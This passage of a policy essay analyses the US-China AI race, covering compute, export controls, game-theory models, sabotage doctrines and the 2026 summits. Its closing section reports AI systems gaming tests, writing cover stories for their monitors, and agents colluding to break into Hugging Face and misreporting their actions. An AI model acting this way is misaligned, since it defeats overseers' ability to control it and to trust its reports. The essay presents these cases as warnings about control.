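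Other ways of counting give different shares. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11% measured by electricity use, but this overstates China's share because its chips need more power for the same work. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the American advantage in actual use is probably smaller than seven to one.

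Fast progress in algorithms also makes a sevenfold gap in compute less of an obstacle. If Ho and colleagues are right that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, a country with a seventh of the compute could train today's best model in about 13 months, provided it had learned the new algorithms by then. This is a rough calculation, because no company puts a whole country's chips into one training run. Chinese developers have mostly caught up in less than 13 months, partly because they don't have to work everything out for themselves.

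### Ways to catch up

Followers learn a lot from published research, and even from products whose makers explain little. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024 without revealing how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described its method. A follower that knows an idea works can skip many of the failed experiments, but it still needs compute to run some of them.

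A country can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Epoch AI found that, on its own index, the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. In July, AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same since. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so downloading helps third countries more than it helps China. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun keeping their best models to themselves, so this option may not last.

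Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in bulk. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and so has an interest in making the charge, but it can point to an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on. Wang also credits distillation with keeping Chinese engineers close behind.

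A distilled model is likely to be weakest where the stronger model gave it few examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse at exploiting software flaws. American companies try to block requests for help with such exploits, which would leave few examples to copy. Followers also need access to the stronger model to distil it. A leader that kept its best system for internal research would deny them that access, but it would lose the sales that help pay for its chips.

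Someone who steals a model's weights catches up with that model at once. Aschenbrenner feared this kind of theft, and AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that AI is making break-ins easier. But the thief still has to work out how to build the next model. With a seventh of the compute, the thief could also run only about a seventh as many copies, which would be a severe handicap in an intelligence explosion, where the copies do the research.

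A model's training methods may be worth more to a thief than its weights. Kaplan says better algorithms have been the main source of Anthropic's recent progress, and an employee who changes jobs can remember an algorithm. A rival that learned the methods could also adapt them to its own chips and keep improving them.

Chinese companies have made up for part of their chip shortage by smuggling and renting. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Meanwhile, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This was generally legal at the time because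 the law covered chip sales, not remote use.

China's own chip industry would give it a supply that Washington could not cut off, but this is the slowest route. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies a chip with data. If it used only Chinese-made memory, the computing power it produces could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's manufacturer also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

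Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* is more optimistic about Chinese chips. It reports that they are already running popular models and starting to be used for training. The two accounts are compatible, because chips that are too few and too weak to match American training runs can still run models for customers, which frees imported chips for training.

### What slows followers down

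Washington began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, yet Chinese developers stayed about seven months behind on average over the following years. This suggests that the controls have not produced a long lead. They may still have slowed Chinese developers, since nobody knows how close those developers would have come with all the chips they wanted. The controls also leaked so badly that their record is weak evidence of what tight ones would do.

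People who run Chinese AI companies think chips matter. Anthropic quotes an executive at one of China's large cloud companies who described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Beijing also contributes to the shortage, along with Washington. Wang points out that it limits purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants Chinese laboratories to buy domestic ones.

The quickest way to undo the controls would be to sell the chips openly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. President Trump approved the H200 and other Hopper chips for sale to China in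 December 2025, but Nvidia has since said it will stop shipping them.

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Developers had probably done most of the training for the models on the Artificial Analysis index before then, so the rule doesn't explain the widening gap there, but its effect could still be substantial. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute.

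If a company releases a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model is on average three months older. That would widen a six-month gap to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also expects a gap of at most nine months. The gap could grow further if a shortage of chips also makes each new model a smaller improvement. But Moonshot may keep some of its access to chips, because American officials would have to find out who is really renting a server in Malaysia, possibly through several intermediaries.

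Chip controls limit what a rival can do with stolen weights or methods but don't prevent the theft, so controls and laboratory security work best together. Security is harder for outsiders to judge than chip controls, and it slows research if researchers may not discuss their results with colleagues. Many researchers in American laboratories come from China, as Wang notes, and strict vetting could send some of them to work for the rival.

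### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios in May 2026. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing.

In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China benefits more from them because its companies and armed forces adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world, and Chinese hackers have broken into more of other countries' infrastructure.

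Anthropic expects the initial lead to grow because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and because AI increasingly does the research itself. Whether this loop is strong enough to widen the lead depends on the returns to research, which are uncertain and also determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, so the figure is better read as the company's judgement than as a forecast from a model.

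In *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl thought the most plausible outcome was that American companies would stay ahead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies gained ground in spreading cheaper technology and putting AI into machines. He divides AI into layers, including the best models, the chips and data centres, the technology that other countries adopt, and AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A country that leads in one layer does not automatically lead in the others.

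Later events have weakened part of his case. He considered the difference between the best American and Chinese models marginal for many practical uses, but the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has since grown. Nvidia has also announced an end to the chip sales that he expected to help China. Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage too. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. This also undermines Anthropic's second scenario, since in both accounts China wins foreign customers mainly on cost.

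Kahl's point about physical systems has held up better. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and no American AI model will close that gap quickly. Anthropic concedes much of this. It rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line and accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using them more widely.

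The main disagreement is over whether a lead in models eventually spreads to everything else. Given enough time, a superintelligence that could design better robots and run factories might extend its owner's lead to every layer. But even in Anthropic's first scenario, the owner has only one to two years before China reaches the same capability. That is long enough to exploit an advantage in hacking and perhaps to field a first generation of better drones, but much too short to build a missile shield.

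### Countries behind both leaders

The faster Europe, Britain and other middle powers can catch up, the less they lose by not being first. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that European developers are six to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute. They warn that Europe may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and declining economically and strategically.

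Following is the cheapest option, because a government that can download a model four to seven months behind the frontier gets most of the benefit without paying for any training. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is good advice if AI progresses gradually. But in an intelligence explosion, a few months' delay could mean missing years' worth of progress, and the leaders might stop releasing their best models.

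Relying on free models to keep up also ties a middle power's interests to those of Chinese developers, who publish the best ones. If Washington slows those developers, the models Europe can download will be further behind. Chinese models also tend to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

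A country that instead buys access to American models gets better AI sooner. But the supplier can raise its prices, hold back its strongest systems or cut off access during a dispute, and a customer with no alternative would have to accept it. Britain has reduced this risk a little by making itself useful to the United States. AISI tests American frontier models with their safeguards off and works with CAISI on Chinese ones, which also gives the British government its own evidence of what the models can do.

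Middle powers could also pool their resources. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe around 5%, and all other countries except the United States around 11% combined. Together, Europe and those other countries would have around 16%, slightly more than China. From 2023 to 2025, China stayed about seven months behind the frontier on average with a smaller share than that, so a joint project could plausibly do about as well.

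However, no single government would control this compute, and much of it may belong to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them own 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever the data centres are. The partners would also have to agree on where to build the laboratory and who could use its models. Negele and colleagues find that little of the top AI talent works in Europe and that Europe's main sources of leverage give it only limited influence. A smaller group could start with something easier, such as shared data centres that run open-weight models, so that its members would still have usable AI if an American supplier cut them off.

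## Whether China is racing, and how it would respond

How far China trails the frontier doesn't show what its government wants. A state straining to overtake America with too few chips might be seven months behind, and so might a state content to copy what works and put its effort into using it. The two would react very differently to an American sprint.

### What the Chinese state is doing

Beijing's main AI programme, AI Plus, focuses on adoption. The State Council's guideline of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers industry, science, consumer goods and public services. As Transformer observed, it doesn't mention superintelligence, but a secret programme wouldn't appear in a public guideline. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025)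 relays a warning from the China specialist Julian Gewirtz that Beijing may be covertly committed to reaching AGI first.

The Chinese government's use of scarce resources is better evidence of its beliefs than its publications are, and its limits on buying Nvidia chips are the most telling example. If it believed that the next few years would decide who dominates the world, it would presumably buy every good chip it could get, even if that hurt Huawei's sales. Instead it accepts weaker models now in exchange for a chip supply that Washington can't cut off later, which makes sense if it expects a long competition.

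Other signs are weaker. Webster wrote in August 2025 that China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States and that many of its centres were reportedly unused. Idle data centres suggest a lack of urgency, but they may be idle because they have the wrong chips or are in the wrong place, and China is now short of compute. Stanford's AI Index put private Chinese investment in AI at $9.3 billion in 2024, about a twelfth of the American figure. This comparison leaves out most state money, which matters more in China.

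Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that neither country was really racing. They noted that governments were spending relatively little on frontier models, researchers were still moving between the leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing the weights of many of their best models. The last point is weaker now because Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold the weights of their best models.

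The Communist Party also has its own reason for caution. According to Webster, it sees AGI as a possible threat to political stability, especially if AGI creates centres of power outside the Party. Chinese technologists know this and have little to gain from promoting AGI in public, so their silence is poor evidence of what they believe.

### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese company leaders do speak openly about superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and the goal was superintelligence. He described three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on their behalf, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. By comparison, Amazon planned to invest about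 $100 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu's roadmap also advertised its data centres and warrants the same scepticism as similar talk from American companies.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In Webster's view, few Chinese organisations behave as if AGI were imminent, and DeepSeek is an important exception.

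Brookings attributes China's focus on other kinds of progress to both its aims and its limits, but the two are hard to separate. One way to do so is to ask what DeepSeek and the government would each do with a million extra Nvidia chips. DeepSeek would probably train a larger model. The government, judging by AI Plus, would want many of the chips in factories, hospitals and ministries. More chips would therefore speed up China's frontier models even without a government decision to race, so a powerful new Chinese model wouldn't show that the government had made one.

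Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". Its leaders would let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what they could through espionage, and count on using the technology better than America does. They might even doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. This strategy fits the public evidence better than a hidden race does, and it also fits what Chinese companies can do with the chips they have.

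The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further, saying that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That fairly describes the claim about the Chinese state, but Wu and Liang set their own goals.

Beijing could also change course quickly, because it has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. The clearest signs would be an order to pool the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance and others in one project, an end to the limits on buying Nvidia's chips, or leading researchers suddenly disappearing from conferences and journals. Webster mentions speculation that a vast military complex near Beijing might one day house a national AGI project. A government that watches for such signs doesn't need to assume in the meantime that China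 is racing.

### When racing is the best move

Some advocates think China's present aims hardly matter, because racing is America's best choice whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue against it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to America and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
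| --- | --- | --- |
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower the value of racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and make war less likely.

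| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless sure the rival won't |
| Cooperation also brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change either side's choice as long as holding back alone is even worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third version, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

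Game theorists call the last version a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing. In this version, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is also stable because neither side wants to be the only one to stop.

A country's best choice then depends on how much it trusts the other. If the chance that China holds back is *p*, America can expect 5*p* from holding back and 1 + 2*p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. If cooperation were worth 4 instead of 5, *p* would have to be above one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But they show why evidence about Chinese aims matters here,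 whereas in the original prisoner's dilemma America had no reason to hold back even if it was certain that China would.

The weakest step is the increase from 3 to 5, because it assumes that the two countries can reach an agreement and that each can check that the other is keeping it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that checking is hard because military and civilian AI often run on the same chips and use the same models, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example with special hardware, and give companies that comply access to government contracts.

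The tables also give both countries the same preferences. If China is a fast follower, it may prefer to copy America's results rather than race. Its payoff for holding back while America raced would then be well above zero, and it might hold back no matter what America did. Quick copying would also reduce what America gained by racing. Washington would then have little reason to hurry because of China, but good reason to guard its laboratories.

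Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier result with a similar model. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since players who expect to meet again can usually sustain cooperation by punishing cheats. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI to others. In both Root's model and the tables, restraint depends on both governments believing that they share a danger.

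### How a race can create its own rival

A country that arms itself for safety can make its neighbours feel less safe. They arm in response, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had no more than a couple of dozen. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States, partly because of the American build-up.

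A rival's AI capabilities are harder to judge than its missile forces, because satellite images can show how many silos it has but not how good its models are. Chip controls, for example, look in Washington like a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival's army, but in Beijing they look like an attempt to keep China poor and weak. Even if the American government weren't racing, Chinese officials would still see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and they might not care whether the money was public or private.

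Rendall and colleagues warn that America could lose a race, that the race could lead to war, or that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. They argue that war could come even if nobody gained a decisive advantage. AI power is hard to measure, and one side might not know that the other had already broken into its command systems, so both could enter a crisis expecting to win. A weaker nuclear power, afraid of losing its deterrent, might also let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for a similar reason.

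So far the security dilemma has been milder than this suggests. After four years of American chip controls and much talk of a race, there is no public sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Perhaps Beijing doesn't believe that superintelligence is near, or perhaps America's inconsistency over chip sales reassured it. Neither would remain true for long if Washington adopted the whole frontier-first package and said why.

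Racing would make it harder for Washington to reassure Beijing, but American restraint might not reassure it much either. Slowing down for a year wouldn't make China trust America because, as Mueller points out, reputations change slowly and foreign audiences notice whatever fits their suspicions.

### Matching an American push

China's most direct response would be to start racing. It could move chips from many companies into one project, give that project first claim on electricity and spend less effort on adoption. It has much less compute than America, but a single project that stopped serving customers could still attempt a very large training run. It could also step up espionage, which is cheaper than building data centres and more useful the more advanced the American models are.

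A Chinese crash programme would remove some of the benefit of the American one. America might stay ahead, but both countries would move faster, leave less time for testing and be less willing to talk. The programme would also slow China's adoption of AI. If Beijing believes that adoption will decide the competition, it may respond in another way.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for such a response is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. Their proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, and because each state knows this, none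 makes the bid.

The saboteurs would start with covert measures, such as spoiling a training run, and move on to open cyberattacks if those failed. As a last resort they would attack data centres with missiles. Under MAIM, a country falling behind could protect itself without racing, by threatening to wreck the leader's project.

The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A forum essay, *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, argues that nuclear retaliation is nearly certain while sabotage may fail, and that this uncertainty encourages gambling. The punishment is also smaller. Suppose sabotage would stop four out of five attempts to build a superintelligence. A leader who risked losing only a $50 billion data centre might think a one-in-five chance of dominating the world was worth taking, whereas no sane leader would start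 a nuclear war with an 80% chance of national destruction.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that sabotage can destroy a data centre but not the algorithms that researchers have already found. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need smaller data centres to train the same model, and these are easier to hide. MAIM could therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it. The evidence that better algorithms produced most of Anthropic's recent progress strengthens this objection.

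MAIM may also become more dangerous as security improves. If laboratories learn to stop spies and hackers, a rival government would have only missiles left to sabotage them with, and it might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret training run was under way there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat deters a country only if it already believes its rival sees superintelligence as worth fighting over. If Chinese officials regard a new American data centre as an ordinary business investment, they may not expect America to treat a Chinese one as a reason for war.

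Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that states had rarely managed cyberattacks with severe and precisely targeted effects. The British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that hacking a company is becoming much easier, though the labs can use similar models to defend themselves.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject sabotage altogether, because a delay could give governments time to negotiate and researchers time to work on safety. They can't say whether the threat of sabotage or an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

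The strongest point in MAIM's favour is that a state that expects to be dominated will consider sabotage whether or not a doctrine calls for it. But MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage deterring every state from making a bid for dominance, so that nobody has to carry it out. In Root's model, the two countries actually sabotage each other, and both end up poorer than if they had cooperated.

### Preventive war

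States have sometimes gone to war because they expected a rival to become too strong to fight later. Rendall and colleagues think either China or the United States might do the same over AI, though they see good reasons for doubt. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the other side's programme. Most importantly, both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a nuclear war over AI development, which looks like ordinary office work. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see an intelligence explosion happening in the other country.

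The frontier-first strategy makes this danger worse because it promises lasting dominance to the winner. That promise becomes more frightening to Beijing as Washington grows more convinced of it. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to refrain from attacking while America builds a superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed with bearable losses.

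Mueller argues that fear of losing the race could give leaders a motive to attack, but they would still have to conclude that attacking was better than the alternatives. Large wars between great powers are usually the easiest to deter because everyone can see how much damage they would do. He worries more about small attacks that are hard to trace, such as sabotaging a power line, launching a cyberattack or killing a researcher. These can escalate, and threatening to retaliate has little effect on an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

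A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter China. If China was losing the race and could wreck the leading American project, it might accept losing its own weaker project in return. A desperate country may also attack even when it is likely to fail. Japan attacked America in 1941, although many of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war, because they thought the alternative was slow defeat.

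Mueller notes that the leader could also be the one to attack, since a state that had just developed AGI might strike to keep its rival from catching up. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there could tempt either side to cut off the other's supply, even if AI hadn't caused the crisis.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what Washington should do if China reached AGI first. Their view of how large the first-mover advantage was affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. People who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were more willing to act against China's AI progress. The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last, an ability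 it would need to develop before a crisis.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the collection she wrote with colleagues that the greatest danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or what they would fight over. America and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure about each other from 1945 to 1962, and they had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks the dangerous period would be shorter if AI development were quick and visible.

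She also expects AGI to help leaders avoid mistakes. A system could estimate how sanctions would damage the country imposing them, or how a rival would interpret a blockade. If rival governments ran separate systems with shared testing methods, their forecasts might agree often enough to give diplomats a common starting point.

Kreps's argument depends on the assumption that governments can see rivals' test results, the size of their training runs and similar signs. She suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring electricity use. But a frontier-first strategy would hide much of this information from rivals, and Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage. Visibility has also declined since she wrote, with companies on both sides keeping some of their best models private.

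Speed also creates its own confusion, because intelligence reports on a rival's AI would go out of date much sooner. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that fierce competition leads companies to test less and raises the risk of international crises. Better forecasts could also sometimes make war more likely, for instance by showing an attacker when its rival was least prepared. Governments could share information, which is the useful part of Kreps's proposal, without speeding up.

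### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that America prepare to survive the transition to AGI, however quickly it comes and whoever leads it, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Under their strategy, America would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them.

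They take the idea from the Cold War, which became more stable once each superpower had missiles that could survive a first strike, because neither then had much to gain from attacking first. The equivalent for AI would include spreading data centres across more sites, some of them in allied countries, keeping spare power equipment and getting better at identifying attackers. If an attack could delay American AI by only a few weeks, China would have less reason to try one. Most of these measures also give China little to fear, because they can't be used to attack it.

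Rideout's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on guessing China's intentions correctly. It costs money, and spreading out data centres makes them less efficient, so a government in a hurry might skip it. It also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Rideout's main weakness is that if a rival with a sudden lead could disarm America within months, there might be no time to develop countermeasures. States build missile shields too slowly for that to be likely, but an attack through computer networks could come much faster.

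### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

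Accounts of the result differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* treats the channel as agreed. Mills reports only that the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. He quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but there was no binding agreement.

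They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The American rule against China's remote use of advanced chips took effect the same day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a public disagreement much like the one in September.

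Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

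*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that a general approves an operation and machines do the rest. An earlier understanding was narrower but clearer. After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

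Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept limits, because a slower pace suits the country that is behind. Limits would also suit the Communist Party, which fears losing control of anything powerful. Beijing would give much stronger evidence by letting foreigners inspect China's largest data centres, and Washington could test whether Beijing is willing by offering the same access to American ones.

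A working channel for incidents would be useful even if Washington and Beijing didn't trust each other. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. If they had broken into Alibaba instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for American sabotage, and Washington would have needed a quick way to explain what had happened.

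## Whether the winner could control what it builds

A state gains a decisive advantage from superintelligence only if the system does what the state wants. If people lose control of the system, the winner can neither use it nor stop it.

Control can also fail partially. Suppose the owners of a very capable system catch it cheating once in every thousand assignments. They might tolerate that in a research assistant, but no sensible general would let it run a strike on a rival's nuclear forces. People would have to check its work at human speed, so the state would need a longer lead over its rivals to get much use from it. Doubts about control therefore reduce what the winner gains, even without a catastrophe.

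### Why hurry makes control harder

Developers shape an AI system's aims through training rather than programming them directly. In reinforcement learning, they reward the system for passing tests, and it may learn to pass them in ways nobody intended. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more capable systems are better at such cheating and will get around safety guardrails if that raises their score. Developers have relied on reading a system's written reasoning to catch cheating. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced unreleased models show less of their reasoning, and that some write cover stories for the people monitoring them.

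A superintelligence would be even harder to supervise, because it might understand its supervisors' methods better than they do. Other AI systems could check its work, but someone would then need to know that those systems were reporting honestly.

Investigating all this takes time, and a country in a race has little to spare. If it is six months ahead, a three-month safety test uses up half its lead. The pressure is worse in an intelligence explosion, where a fault that testers miss in one model could affect its successors before anyone notices. A frightened government might also put new systems into its armed forces before it had good reason to trust them.

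### What happened in 2026

The clearest public evidence on control comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although they recognised this was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents also falsified part of their account of what they did, always on a small scale.

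METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked some of the data, and had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. The motives of the attacking agents are therefore less certain than the attack itself.

The agents were trying to get a good test score, not power, and they did little economic damage. A government should still worry, because hundreds of agents with narrow assignments organised themselves to get past the limits on them. They did so in hacking, the field where an AI lead would be useful soonest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view from one of METR's investigators published in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the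 last. Both are predictions about more capable systems, so records from July can't confirm them.

By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also come to doubt that the companies could safely release their strongest models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates who spoke to Mills. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both companies, had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

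A company may hold back a model because customers could misuse it, but that risk would matter little to a government that kept the model for itself. Mills's sources also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in the companies' own tests, a problem that a state using a superintelligence in secret would still face. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how widely their colleagues agree, but employees of AI companies have little to gain financially from such warnings.

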